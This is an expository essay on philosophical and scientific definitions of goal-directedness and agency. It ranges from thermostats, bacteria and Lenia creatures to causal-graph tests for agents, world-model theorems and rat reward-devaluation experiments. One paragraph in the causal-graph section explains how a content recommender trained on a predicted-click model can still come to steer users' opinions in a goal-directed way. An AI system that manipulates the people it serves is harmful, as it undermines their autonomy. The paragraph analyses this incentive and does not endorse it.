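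Nagel's last version allows for this. It requires the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent except for the balance that the system itself creates. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the steam supply of an engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because nothing returns the marble to the bottom if the bowl is shattered. Requiring a complicated causal route from disturbance to correction does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which would still be just a pendulum.

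Negative feedback distinguishes a thermostat from a ball in a bowl better than independence does. In a thermostat, one part registers the error and another acts on it, so we can cut the wire between them or turn the dial to 15 degrees without changing the room or the heater. Nothing in the ball registers how far it is from the bottom, and we can change where it comes to rest only by changing the bowl. This difference fits the idea of goal guidance, which requires something to stand in for the state that does not yet exist.

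Bedau himself thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If a marble in a bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble's return to the bottom would benefit the animal and would be part of a goal-directed system. But the marble would move exactly as before, so on this view no study of a system's movements could settle whether it has a goal. Value also seems unnecessary in some cases. A torpedo that kept hunting ships after the war ended might benefit nobody, but it would still have a goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel as leaving open whether the distinction between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis.

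### Missing goals and rival goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem for explaining goal-directed behaviour by feedback from the goal. When a cat crouches at a mousehole after the mouse has gone, its behaviour is as goal-directed as it would be if the mouse were there, but no signal from the mouse can be guiding it. People have likewise searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. If goal-directed behaviour requires feedback from the goal, none of this behaviour is goal-directed.

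A counterfactual reply is that the cat is after a mouse because it would pounce if one came out. This works for many cases, but Scheffler's other example, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door, shows how it can fail. We want to say that the dog would leave if the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold and stay, even though getting out was its goal a moment earlier. We could add "provided that its goal hasn't changed", but then the definition of a goal would contain the word "goal".

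Another reply puts the goal inside the system. Frederick Adams argued that feedback compares the world with a representation of the target, so the target need not exist. In a thermostat, the position of the dial is that representation. If the heater is broken, the room will never reach 20 degrees, but the set point is still 20. This account works well for the cat at the empty mousehole, provided that we can find something in the cat that corresponds to the dial.

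The opposite problem is that a behaviour can fit too many goals. The cat at the mousehole might be after food or a plaything, and its crouch looks the same either way. Okasha discusses an example from Larry Wright that suggests how to decide between candidates. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. According to Wright, it also keeps their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Artificial lamps can make light and oxygen vary independently, and the plankton then respond to the light. Wright concluded that constant light is the goal of the behaviour, and constant oxygen is its function, the benefit that explains why the behaviour exists. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the distinction between goal and function holds either way.

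Intervening on a system can rule out many candidate goals, but it won't always leave just one. If we hold a candle to a thermostat's sensor, the heater goes off and the room stays cold. Strictly, the device keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, and it keeps the room at 20 only while the sensor and the room are at the same temperature. We still say that its goal is a warm room, because we have normal conditions in mind and because people install thermostats to keep rooms warm.

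### Turning persistence into a number

Lee and McShea set the search for a definition aside and measured persistence and plasticity in systems that nearly everyone accepts as goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. On an open line R is one half. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that wanders at random scores about 0. Walls and corners change R, because they limit where even a random wanderer can go.

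To measure plasticity, they plot the length of a system's path against its starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line with slope S. Plasticity is Q = 1/S. A system that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1, so its plasticity is 1. If each extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

They applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a narrow channel in which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. A bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so it gradually drifts up the gradient, a behaviour called chemotaxis. With positions sampled every half second, the bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 over most of the channel, which means that about 52% of their moves were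 up the gradient. Their plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another further up the gradient.

The other subject was a person who searched for a hidden heat source by moving one finger along grid lines on a metal plate. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units, and plasticity was 0.176.

Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacterial and human results, which don't show that bacteria are more plastic than people. The person could feel the heat only from about four units away on average, so much of each path was blind search. The finger could move only along the grid, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so even a perfect diagonal search would have scored only about 0.71. The bacterial figure leaves out every bacterium that didn't reach the finishing line while the camera was following it.

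The measurements support treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, since persistence rose when the person came within range of the heat. Lee and McShea also argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The two experiments are too different to establish this, but a thought experiment makes it plausible. Someone might zigzag towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring them closer, and so be persistent but inefficient. Someone else might drift aimlessly most of the time and only rarely dash straight towards the goal.

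We can't use the formulas to determine whether a system has a goal, because we have to know where the goal is before we can count moves towards it, and Lee and McShea set no score above which a system qualifies. A ball rolling down the side of a bowl full of syrup would go straight to the bottom and stop, and would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

### Guidance from a larger field

In *Agency as Internal Control*, written with Gunnar Babcock, McShea gives a different explanation of how goal-directed systems can be persistent and plastic. A small entity moves within a larger field, and the field guides it back whenever it strays. Their main example is a dung beetle, which rolls a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps to a straight course over stones and through grass using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted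 beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle's nervous system is necessary too, but Babcock and McShea argue that it could not supply the guidance alone, because a fixed internal route would fail at the first stumble.

Like feedback, this account answers the puzzle about the future, since the light is there now. But the light seems to give the insect a direction more than a destination. An insect that used the same sky to return to a pile would have the opposite goal under the same field, so the difference would be inside the insects. The empty mousehole is also awkward for the account, because an absent mouse produces no field. Babcock and McShea can reply that wants are themselves fields, large patterns of neural activity that guide the smaller motor centres within them. That reply brings the theory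 much closer to the view that something inside the animal stands in for the goal.

Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity guides it to the bottom. This doesn't trouble them, because they don't think goal-directedness is enough for agency. They think the fields that guide an agent must lie mainly within it. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is goal-directed, in their sense, but isn't the agent of that movement. A swimmer who heads out to sea to get away from noisy children is an agent, because her own wants direct her limbs. A bacterium is an agent to some degree because it controls its flagellum, the filament that propels it, whereas the rock controls no part of itself.

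### Goals as attractors

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, tries to derive persistence, plasticity and feedback from the mathematical idea of an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system moves into from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin of attraction. Plasticity then means that the basin contains many different states, and persistence means that a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin.

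The bottom of a bowl is an attractor too, so Heylighen restricts goals to attractors that are far from equilibrium. A system far from equilibrium needs a continual supply of energy to stay as it is, as an animal needs food. A ball at rest needs no such supply, so the restriction excludes it. But the restriction doesn't exclude the vortex that forms as a bath drains, an example Bedau mentions. The vortex lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it, and it forms again if we stir it gently, but few people would say that it has a goal.

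The restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied Lenia, a cellular automaton in which each cell holds a value between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly. Some patterns in Lenia keep their shape as they travel across the grid, and enthusiasts call them creatures. Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible, so nearby cells updated without information from them. They then released four kinds of creature in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions.

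Contact with an invisible region can destroy a creature. Three of the four kinds of creature tended to turn away from these regions or go around them, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died. To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a small invisible patch at each point of each creature's body. A patch on one side generally made the creature turn toward the other. Creatures made large turns only when their shape became badly distorted and recovered slowly. The spots that produced these turns lay next to spots where a patch killed the creature or left it unable to recover.

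Cool and colleagues explain this with attractors. A creature's shape is an attractor, but its heading is free to vary, because a creature that turns from north to east is still the same creature. It can therefore recover from a disturbance that nearly destroys its shape but end up facing a new direction. In the three successful kinds, the new direction usually leads away from the danger. If the creatures have a goal, it is presumably to keep their shape, and avoiding danger is a by-product.

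Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes its creatures however rich their behavior. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place the ball, the creatures and living things on one scale, according to the structure of their attractors. Michael Levin, one of their co-authors, makes a similar case for living tissues. A defender of the restriction could restate it without energy, by requiring that continual activity maintain the system's state. Lenia creatures would qualify, because they last only while growth and decay in their cells balance. A ball resting at the bottom of a bowl would not, though the bath vortex still would.

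The experiment counts against energy as the dividing line, but it is weaker evidence that the creatures have goals. Cool and colleagues picked patterns already known to be stable, so their recovery from some disturbances is unsurprising. The researchers also stress that each creature has a fixed tendency to turn away from danger, and could instead have had one to turn towards it.

Treating goals as attractors also makes it hard to count any outcome as a mistake, since wherever the system settles is, by definition, its attractor. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another, which we would call an error. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain this error as a breakdown of coordination among the infant's goals and patterns of movement, which requires more structure than a single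 attractor has.

### Does a goal have to be represented?

The most familiar way for an absent state to guide behaviour is for someone to intend to bring it about. This avoids backward causation, because the intention comes before the action. But Okasha reports that Nagel rejected it as a general account, because a tadpole's development into a frog seemed to him clearly goal-directed, and nothing in the tadpole resembles a desire to be a frog. The biologist Ernst Mayr instead proposed an evolved program, mainly a set of instructions in DNA, which exists before the process it guides. Nagel objected that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program. Okasha answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate matter from what makes it goal-directed, so a program could make it goal-directed even if we can observe only the process.

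A thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees in a very thin sense. It stands in for a temperature that the room doesn't have, and the device uses it to control the heater, but the thermostat can't consider what would happen if the window were open. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) argues that the ability to consider such possibilities separates cognition from other kinds of flexible behaviour. The paper argues against a generous reading of Peter Godfrey-Smith's thesis that cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with a complex environment. On that reading, bacteria have cognition because they change what they do in response to cues.

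Corcoran and colleagues start from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which living things survive by staying within a limited range of states. A fish on dry land has left its range and must get back quickly. In this framework, even a single cell embodies a model of its surroundings and "expects", without any consciousness, to be in states it can survive. Corcoran and colleagues concede that a system may fit this description without carrying out the computations the description involves.

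They then distinguish several ways of coping with uncertainty. An organism may correct departures from its normal range as they occur, which is homeostasis, or anticipate and prevent them, which is predictive regulation or *allostasis*. Either can produce flexible and well-adapted behaviour. They argue that cognition begins only when an organism can detach itself from its present situation and work out what would follow in situations that don't hold.

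The alternative view is that regulation is enough, and chemotaxis is a good case for comparing the two. An *E. coli* bacterium makes longer runs when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so something in the cell must register change over time. Making longer runs up the gradient than down it is enough to carry the cell up the gradient on average. The cell does not need a map of the channel or a representation of its far end.

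The bacteria in Lee and McShea's recordings were moving towards a chemical that they can't digest. This doesn't prove that they respond to a cue without any grasp of the outcome, because people enjoy diet cola even though it gives them almost no energy, and people can certainly think about outcomes. A better test would be to change what a behaviour leads to, give the organism a chance to learn about the change, and see whether it stops.

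Much of the dispute is about the word "cognition". Corcoran and colleagues call single-celled organisms "simple biological agents", so their criterion is compatible with bacteria having agency, and having goals in the sense of states that they tend to bring about. But they deny that bacteria entertain those states. The run-and-tumble rule is no evidence that bacteria do, because it only requires comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago.

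## Adaptation: acting differently if actions had different effects

One way to test whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome is to break the link between the action and the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues accordingly define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent, meaning that it acts as it does because it "expects" the action to lead to something it wants. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this standard, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Definitions based only on a system's actual behaviour, such as those that measure how briefly a goal summarises that behaviour, may count the rock as an agent.

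### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. If we change the first and hold every variable except these two fixed, the second changes too.

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, X, matches its choice only 75% of the time. Otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. The reward, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

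This graph shows what the mouse's choice affects but not why the mouse makes it. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how often the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. They call the result a mechanised causal graph.

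```
        +--------------------------------+
        |                                |
        v                                |
   mouse's rule <----- ice rule     cheese rule
        |                  |             |
        v                  v             v
    choice D -------> position X ---> reward U
```

Researchers who use causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, changing the ice doesn't change where the experimenter puts the cheese. Agents violate this assumption. The two arrows pointing to the mouse's rule mean that the mouse would follow a different rule if the ice or the placement of the cheese were different.

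An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable, but only an intervention on a mechanism can reveal adaptation. She might pick the mouse up on one trial and put it on the left, which sets X once and gives the mouse no chance to change its policy. Or she might intervene on a mechanism by changing the ice on every trial and letting the mouse get used to it. She would then measure the mouse's policy by watching many trials after its behaviour had settled.

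If the mouse goes right, it ends up on the right 75% of the time and finds cheese there 90% of the time, which contributes 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to its chance of success. It slips to the left the other 25% of the time and finds cheese there 10% of the time, which adds 0.025. Its total chance is 70%, compared with 30% if it goes left. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes one mechanism or both.

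| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

If the mouse switches to the left when the ice usually carries it the wrong way, it is adapting to the effects of its choice. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would do equally well in the first row but would keep turning right in the second.

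### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that takes a list of variables and identifies which are decisions and which are utilities, the outcomes the decisions serve.

1. Take two variables, V and W, and fix all the others by intervention. Change W and see whether V responds. If it does, draw an arrow from W to V. Do this for every ordered pair, mechanisms included.
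2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut W off from everything it affects. If the mechanism of V still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
3. Restore those effects and cut V off from everything *it* affects. If the mechanism of V now stops responding, it had been responding for the sake of what V brings about.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

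To apply the tests to the mouse, suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to cheese. The reward affects nothing else, so there is nothing to cut in step 2. For step 3, the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then no longer affects the mouse's policy. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the reward its utility.

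A mechanism can also respond to another without serving any purpose. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. The argument for the proposal was that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions, and the ordinary causal graph seems to support this. But developers usually fit the user model to past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to the content they saw, the fitted model would make different predictions, and the recommender would learn a different policy. The predictions don't adapt for a purpose, so the procedure doesn't classify them as a decision. They still pass the change on to the recommender, which therefore influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary graph doesn't show this because it has no arrows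 between mechanisms.

### Which variables and which interventions?

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision, utility and agent correctly under five assumptions. Some of these are very demanding. For example, agents must respond optimally to every intervention and never switch between equally good policies without a reason, and real mice don't meet either requirement. The procedure can still find a decision under weaker conditions, if the agent cares enough about some variable in the model and the experimenter can change which policy is best in a way the agent can respond to. But it may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

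Another assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms that pass the tests in steps 2 and 3, which rules out false positives by assumption. The theorem therefore shows that, if only agents adapt in this way, the procedure finds them. The claim that only agents do so needs a separate argument.

The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. This is feasible in a software simulation, but for a firm or a government it usually has to be a thought experiment. Negative results are hard to interpret too. A mouse that keeps going right may not have noticed the change, or the change may be too small to affect which direction is better. For example, if the cheese were on the right 60% of the time instead of 90%, going right would still be better, with a 55% chance of success.

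Kenton and colleagues give two cases in which the remaining assumption, about how decisions and utilities connect, fails. In one, a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, and the procedure merges them into a single agent. In the other, each of two players affects only the other's reward. The first player's policy can still affect her own reward, because the second player may adapt to it, but the procedure doesn't recognise her as an agent.

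The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If we leave out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues don't regard these results as contradictory, since each describes part of what the designer did. But labelling the thermometer a decision doesn't show that it decided anything.

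The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent seeking reward. Kenton expects that merging variables like this will not usually change whether a model contains any agents, but has no results on the question. Ryan Carey, in a comment on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, noted that the test works well on models whose variables already divide neatly into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Someone has to make that division before applying the test, and how they make it affects the result for the thermostat.

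### Whose adaptation counts?

A thermostat on its own fails the test, because if its heater were altered to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was too cold. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the system that includes the training is an agent. The trained policy alone usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

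They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains why a thermostat suits its job so well. But the same reasoning applies to the rock in the pipe if a householder chose it for its size. She would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so she and the rock together adapt. We could instead credit adaptation only to the smallest system that would still show it. In both cases that system is a person, so neither the rock nor the thermostat qualifies.

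Evolution raises the same question on a longer timescale. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat at once, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to a given change. The speed also helps identify what is adapting. If fur thickens only over generations, the lineage has adapted, even if no individual animal has.

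Software makes it harder to separate a system from the process that created it. A language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen may still behave differently if it is told in its instructions that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them. MacDermott and colleagues think that language models probably belong with the creatures that learn from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. So a model's policy can change while its weights stay fixed, if "policy" means how the model uses commands during one session. But "policy" could also mean the complete rule that links everything the model might read to what it does next, and that rule never changes. A mouse might likewise have one fixed rule that links its whole life history to its next move, and on that description it never adapts its policy either. *Agency as a New Organizing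 Abstraction for Computer Science* handles this by distinguishing systems that execute a policy from systems that generate one. It places a range of intermediate cases between a fixed procedure and a system that composes new courses of action from a stated goal. In a system that generates policies, the process that produces them can stay fixed while the policies change.

A thermostat could be an intermediate case. Suppose an engineer adds a routine that reverses the switch whenever the room has been getting colder for ten minutes with the heater on. If the heater were altered so that it cooled the room, this thermostat would adapt without anyone's help, so it would pass the test for that change. It would still fail if someone moved its sensor to another room. A system can satisfy the criterion for some changes and not for others, so it is more reasonable to ask how wide a range of changes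 it can handle than whether it adapts at all.

### Agency as time travel

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Saving Time* (2021) that "agency is time travel". He describes an agent as a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. The agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses an action because of them, so in a sense the consequence causes the action that precedes it. In his account, an abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the choice, and then the consequences themselves, so nothing really travels backwards.

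Kenton and colleagues think their definition closely matches Garrabrant's. In the mouse's graph, the ordinary arrows run forwards from the choice to the position and the reward, while the arrows between mechanisms run from the position and the reward back to the choice. Here too, the causation only appears to run backwards, because the ice was slippery before the mouse moved. But only Garrabrant's account requires the agent to have a model of the future. A mouse that tries both directions and repeats whatever worked would satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition even without one.

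Garrabrant also thinks that Judea Pearl's standard causal graphs can't yet express his idea. An abstract model of the consequences is a simplified version of the detailed consequences, so a standard graph would have an arrow from the detailed version to the simplified one, but he needs the simplified one to come first. Mechanism variables partly avoid this problem, since the slipperiness of the ice is not a summary of where the mouse lands on a particular trial. But the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule leaves out whatever happens inside the mouse.

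### What adaptation requires inside a system

Some definitions explicitly require an internal model. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from Kenton and colleagues' definition and propose three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They judge that a thermostat meets only the first condition, and in the simplest way. But if adapting to a wide enough range of changes requires a model, the second condition follows from the third.

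In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and knows how the environment has changed. The agent must choose well, without trial and error, after any change to any variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes. They prove that its policies then contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

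A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a woman wants to carry an umbrella if and only if it rains, and minds both kinds of mistake equally. The chance of rain is 20%. We tell her that, with probability m, a machine will make it rain, and that otherwise it will leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now m + 0.2(1 − m), which passes one half when m reaches 0.375. If we see her start to carry an umbrella at that point, we can calculate that the ordinary chance of rain is 20%. Richens and Everitt use the same method with more variables to find out which variables affect which others.

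If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible expected utility, we can still recover an approximate causal model, though we may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find good policies after such changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on the patients, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

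This theorem covers less than its title might suggest. It is about agents that respond well without retraining, so it doesn't apply to a mouse that learns about the new ice by slipping on it. A mouse that changed direction as soon as it saw the ice would be closer to the agents in the theorem. Experiments that change what a rat's action brings use a similar contrast between responding immediately and relearning. The theorem also requires that the decision not affect the variables on which its success depends. The mouse's choice violates this requirement because it changes the mouse's position, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states the same conclusion for tasks in which the decision does affect the environment.

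Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change the goal instead of the environment. Their agent can see the complete state of a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's policy alone, we can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

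|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is one half and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, if it can handle goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that is competent at long-term goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one goal to another. Suppose an action works 70% of the time and the agent will take it ten times. We offer the agent two ways to win: the action works more than r times, or it works at most r times. With r = 6, the first has a 65% chance and the second 35%, so the agent should aim for the first. With r = 7, the second has a 62% chance, so the agent should switch to it. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the action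 works about 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

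An agent whose goals are all one step away needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no useful bounds on these probabilities. A thermostat that reacts to each reading as it comes is much closer to this case.

Adapting to a changed world also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. If two features of the world always change together, an agent can pursue its goals by predicting the pair, without knowing which feature affects the other. But if someone intervenes on one of them, the agent needs to know whether the other will change too. The 2024 theorem is therefore more directly relevant to counterfactual adaptation than the 2025 theorem, even though the 2025 theorem covers long sequences of actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under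 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their world.

In both theorems, "having a model" means that someone who knew the agent's complete policy could calculate the model from it. Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also meet their conditions. The theorems also don't show that everything with such a policy is an agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) follows Richens and Everitt in defining an agent as a map from interventions to policies, but adds that its results also apply to systems that are not agents.

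### Good regulators and trivial models

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem establishes much less than the title states. It shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and its response could be the same for every state.

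Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. They describe the regulator and its environment as two connected machines that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if, from some starting states, the combined system never leaves that set. They prove that an observer can then interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it receives information.

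The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off, the system repeats a cycle of four states.

1. The heater is on and the room is at 19 degrees.
2. The heater is on and the room is at 20 degrees.
3. The heater is off and the room is at 21 degrees.
4. The heater is off and the room is at 20 degrees.

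When the heater is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when the heater is off, as believing that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as they should. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater runs for one step, the room must then be at 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20, and the thermostat switches the heater off and moves to a belief that includes 21.

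Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer supplies much of this by choosing where the regulator ends, what counts as good and which states to consider. The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence in a complicated way. The theorem applies to both, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other regulators.

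It also requires no adaptation to a changed environment. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches on at 19 degrees and the room falls to 18, a reading that is impossible according to the beliefs we attributed to the thermostat. The thermostat stays on, still "believing" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and the room gets colder.

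## Animal experiments that change what an action brings

A thermostat keeps switching its machine on even after an engineer turns the heater into a cooler. Psychologists have made comparable changes to the surroundings of rats and chicks to test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for this, which Bernhard Hommel summarises in *GOALIATH* (2021). An action meets the belief criterion if the animal shows that it knows what the action leads to, and the desire criterion if it shows that it wants that outcome.

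In an experiment, this means that the action must depend on both the link between action and outcome and the outcome's current value. A goal-directed rat should press a lever less if pressing stops producing food, or if it no longer wants the food. The belief criterion is close to the causal definition of an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The desire criterion adds a test in which the effects stay the same but their value changes. Hommel thinks the criteria bring in more theory than a definition of goals needs. But the experiments measure only how behaviour changes, so we can accept their results without deciding whether a rat has beliefs.

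### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing, the first group pressed less than the control group.

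Both groups had developed an aversion, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

The final test has to take place without food. If pressing still produced the food, a rat could press, taste something disgusting and press less from then on. Any process that weakens behaviour after bad results could cause this, even in a rat that had no idea what pressing would bring. Without food, the rat never experiences a press followed by something it dislikes. It has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is disgusting.

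In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats in the unrewarded test, but pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. Anyone who ran only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that these rats had been pressing to get the pellets.

Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (2019), rats learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. Each rat then had an hour with 15 grams of one food, followed by a ten-minute test in which it could perform both actions but neither was rewarded. A general loss of hunger would reduce both actions, so a drop in only one suggests that the rat is pursuing a particular outcome.

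A rat may fail such a test even though it knows what its action leads to. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how much it works for a sugar solution, but only if the rat has already tried both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the rat would seem not to care about the outcome.

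Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found something similar with illness. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Immediately after the sugar session, eight rats received an injection that causes illness. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less than the others, but the earlier action just as much. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness cut back on the earlier action too.

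Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action some way from the food depends on the food's value as the rat has experienced it. An action right beside the food is also affected by a simpler process, in which signs of food attract the animal, so a drop in that action is weaker evidence of a goal.

### Breaking the link

A procedure known as contingency degradation tests the belief criterion more directly. The experimenter continues to reward presses but also delivers food when the rat has not pressed. The contingency between pressing and food is

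ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

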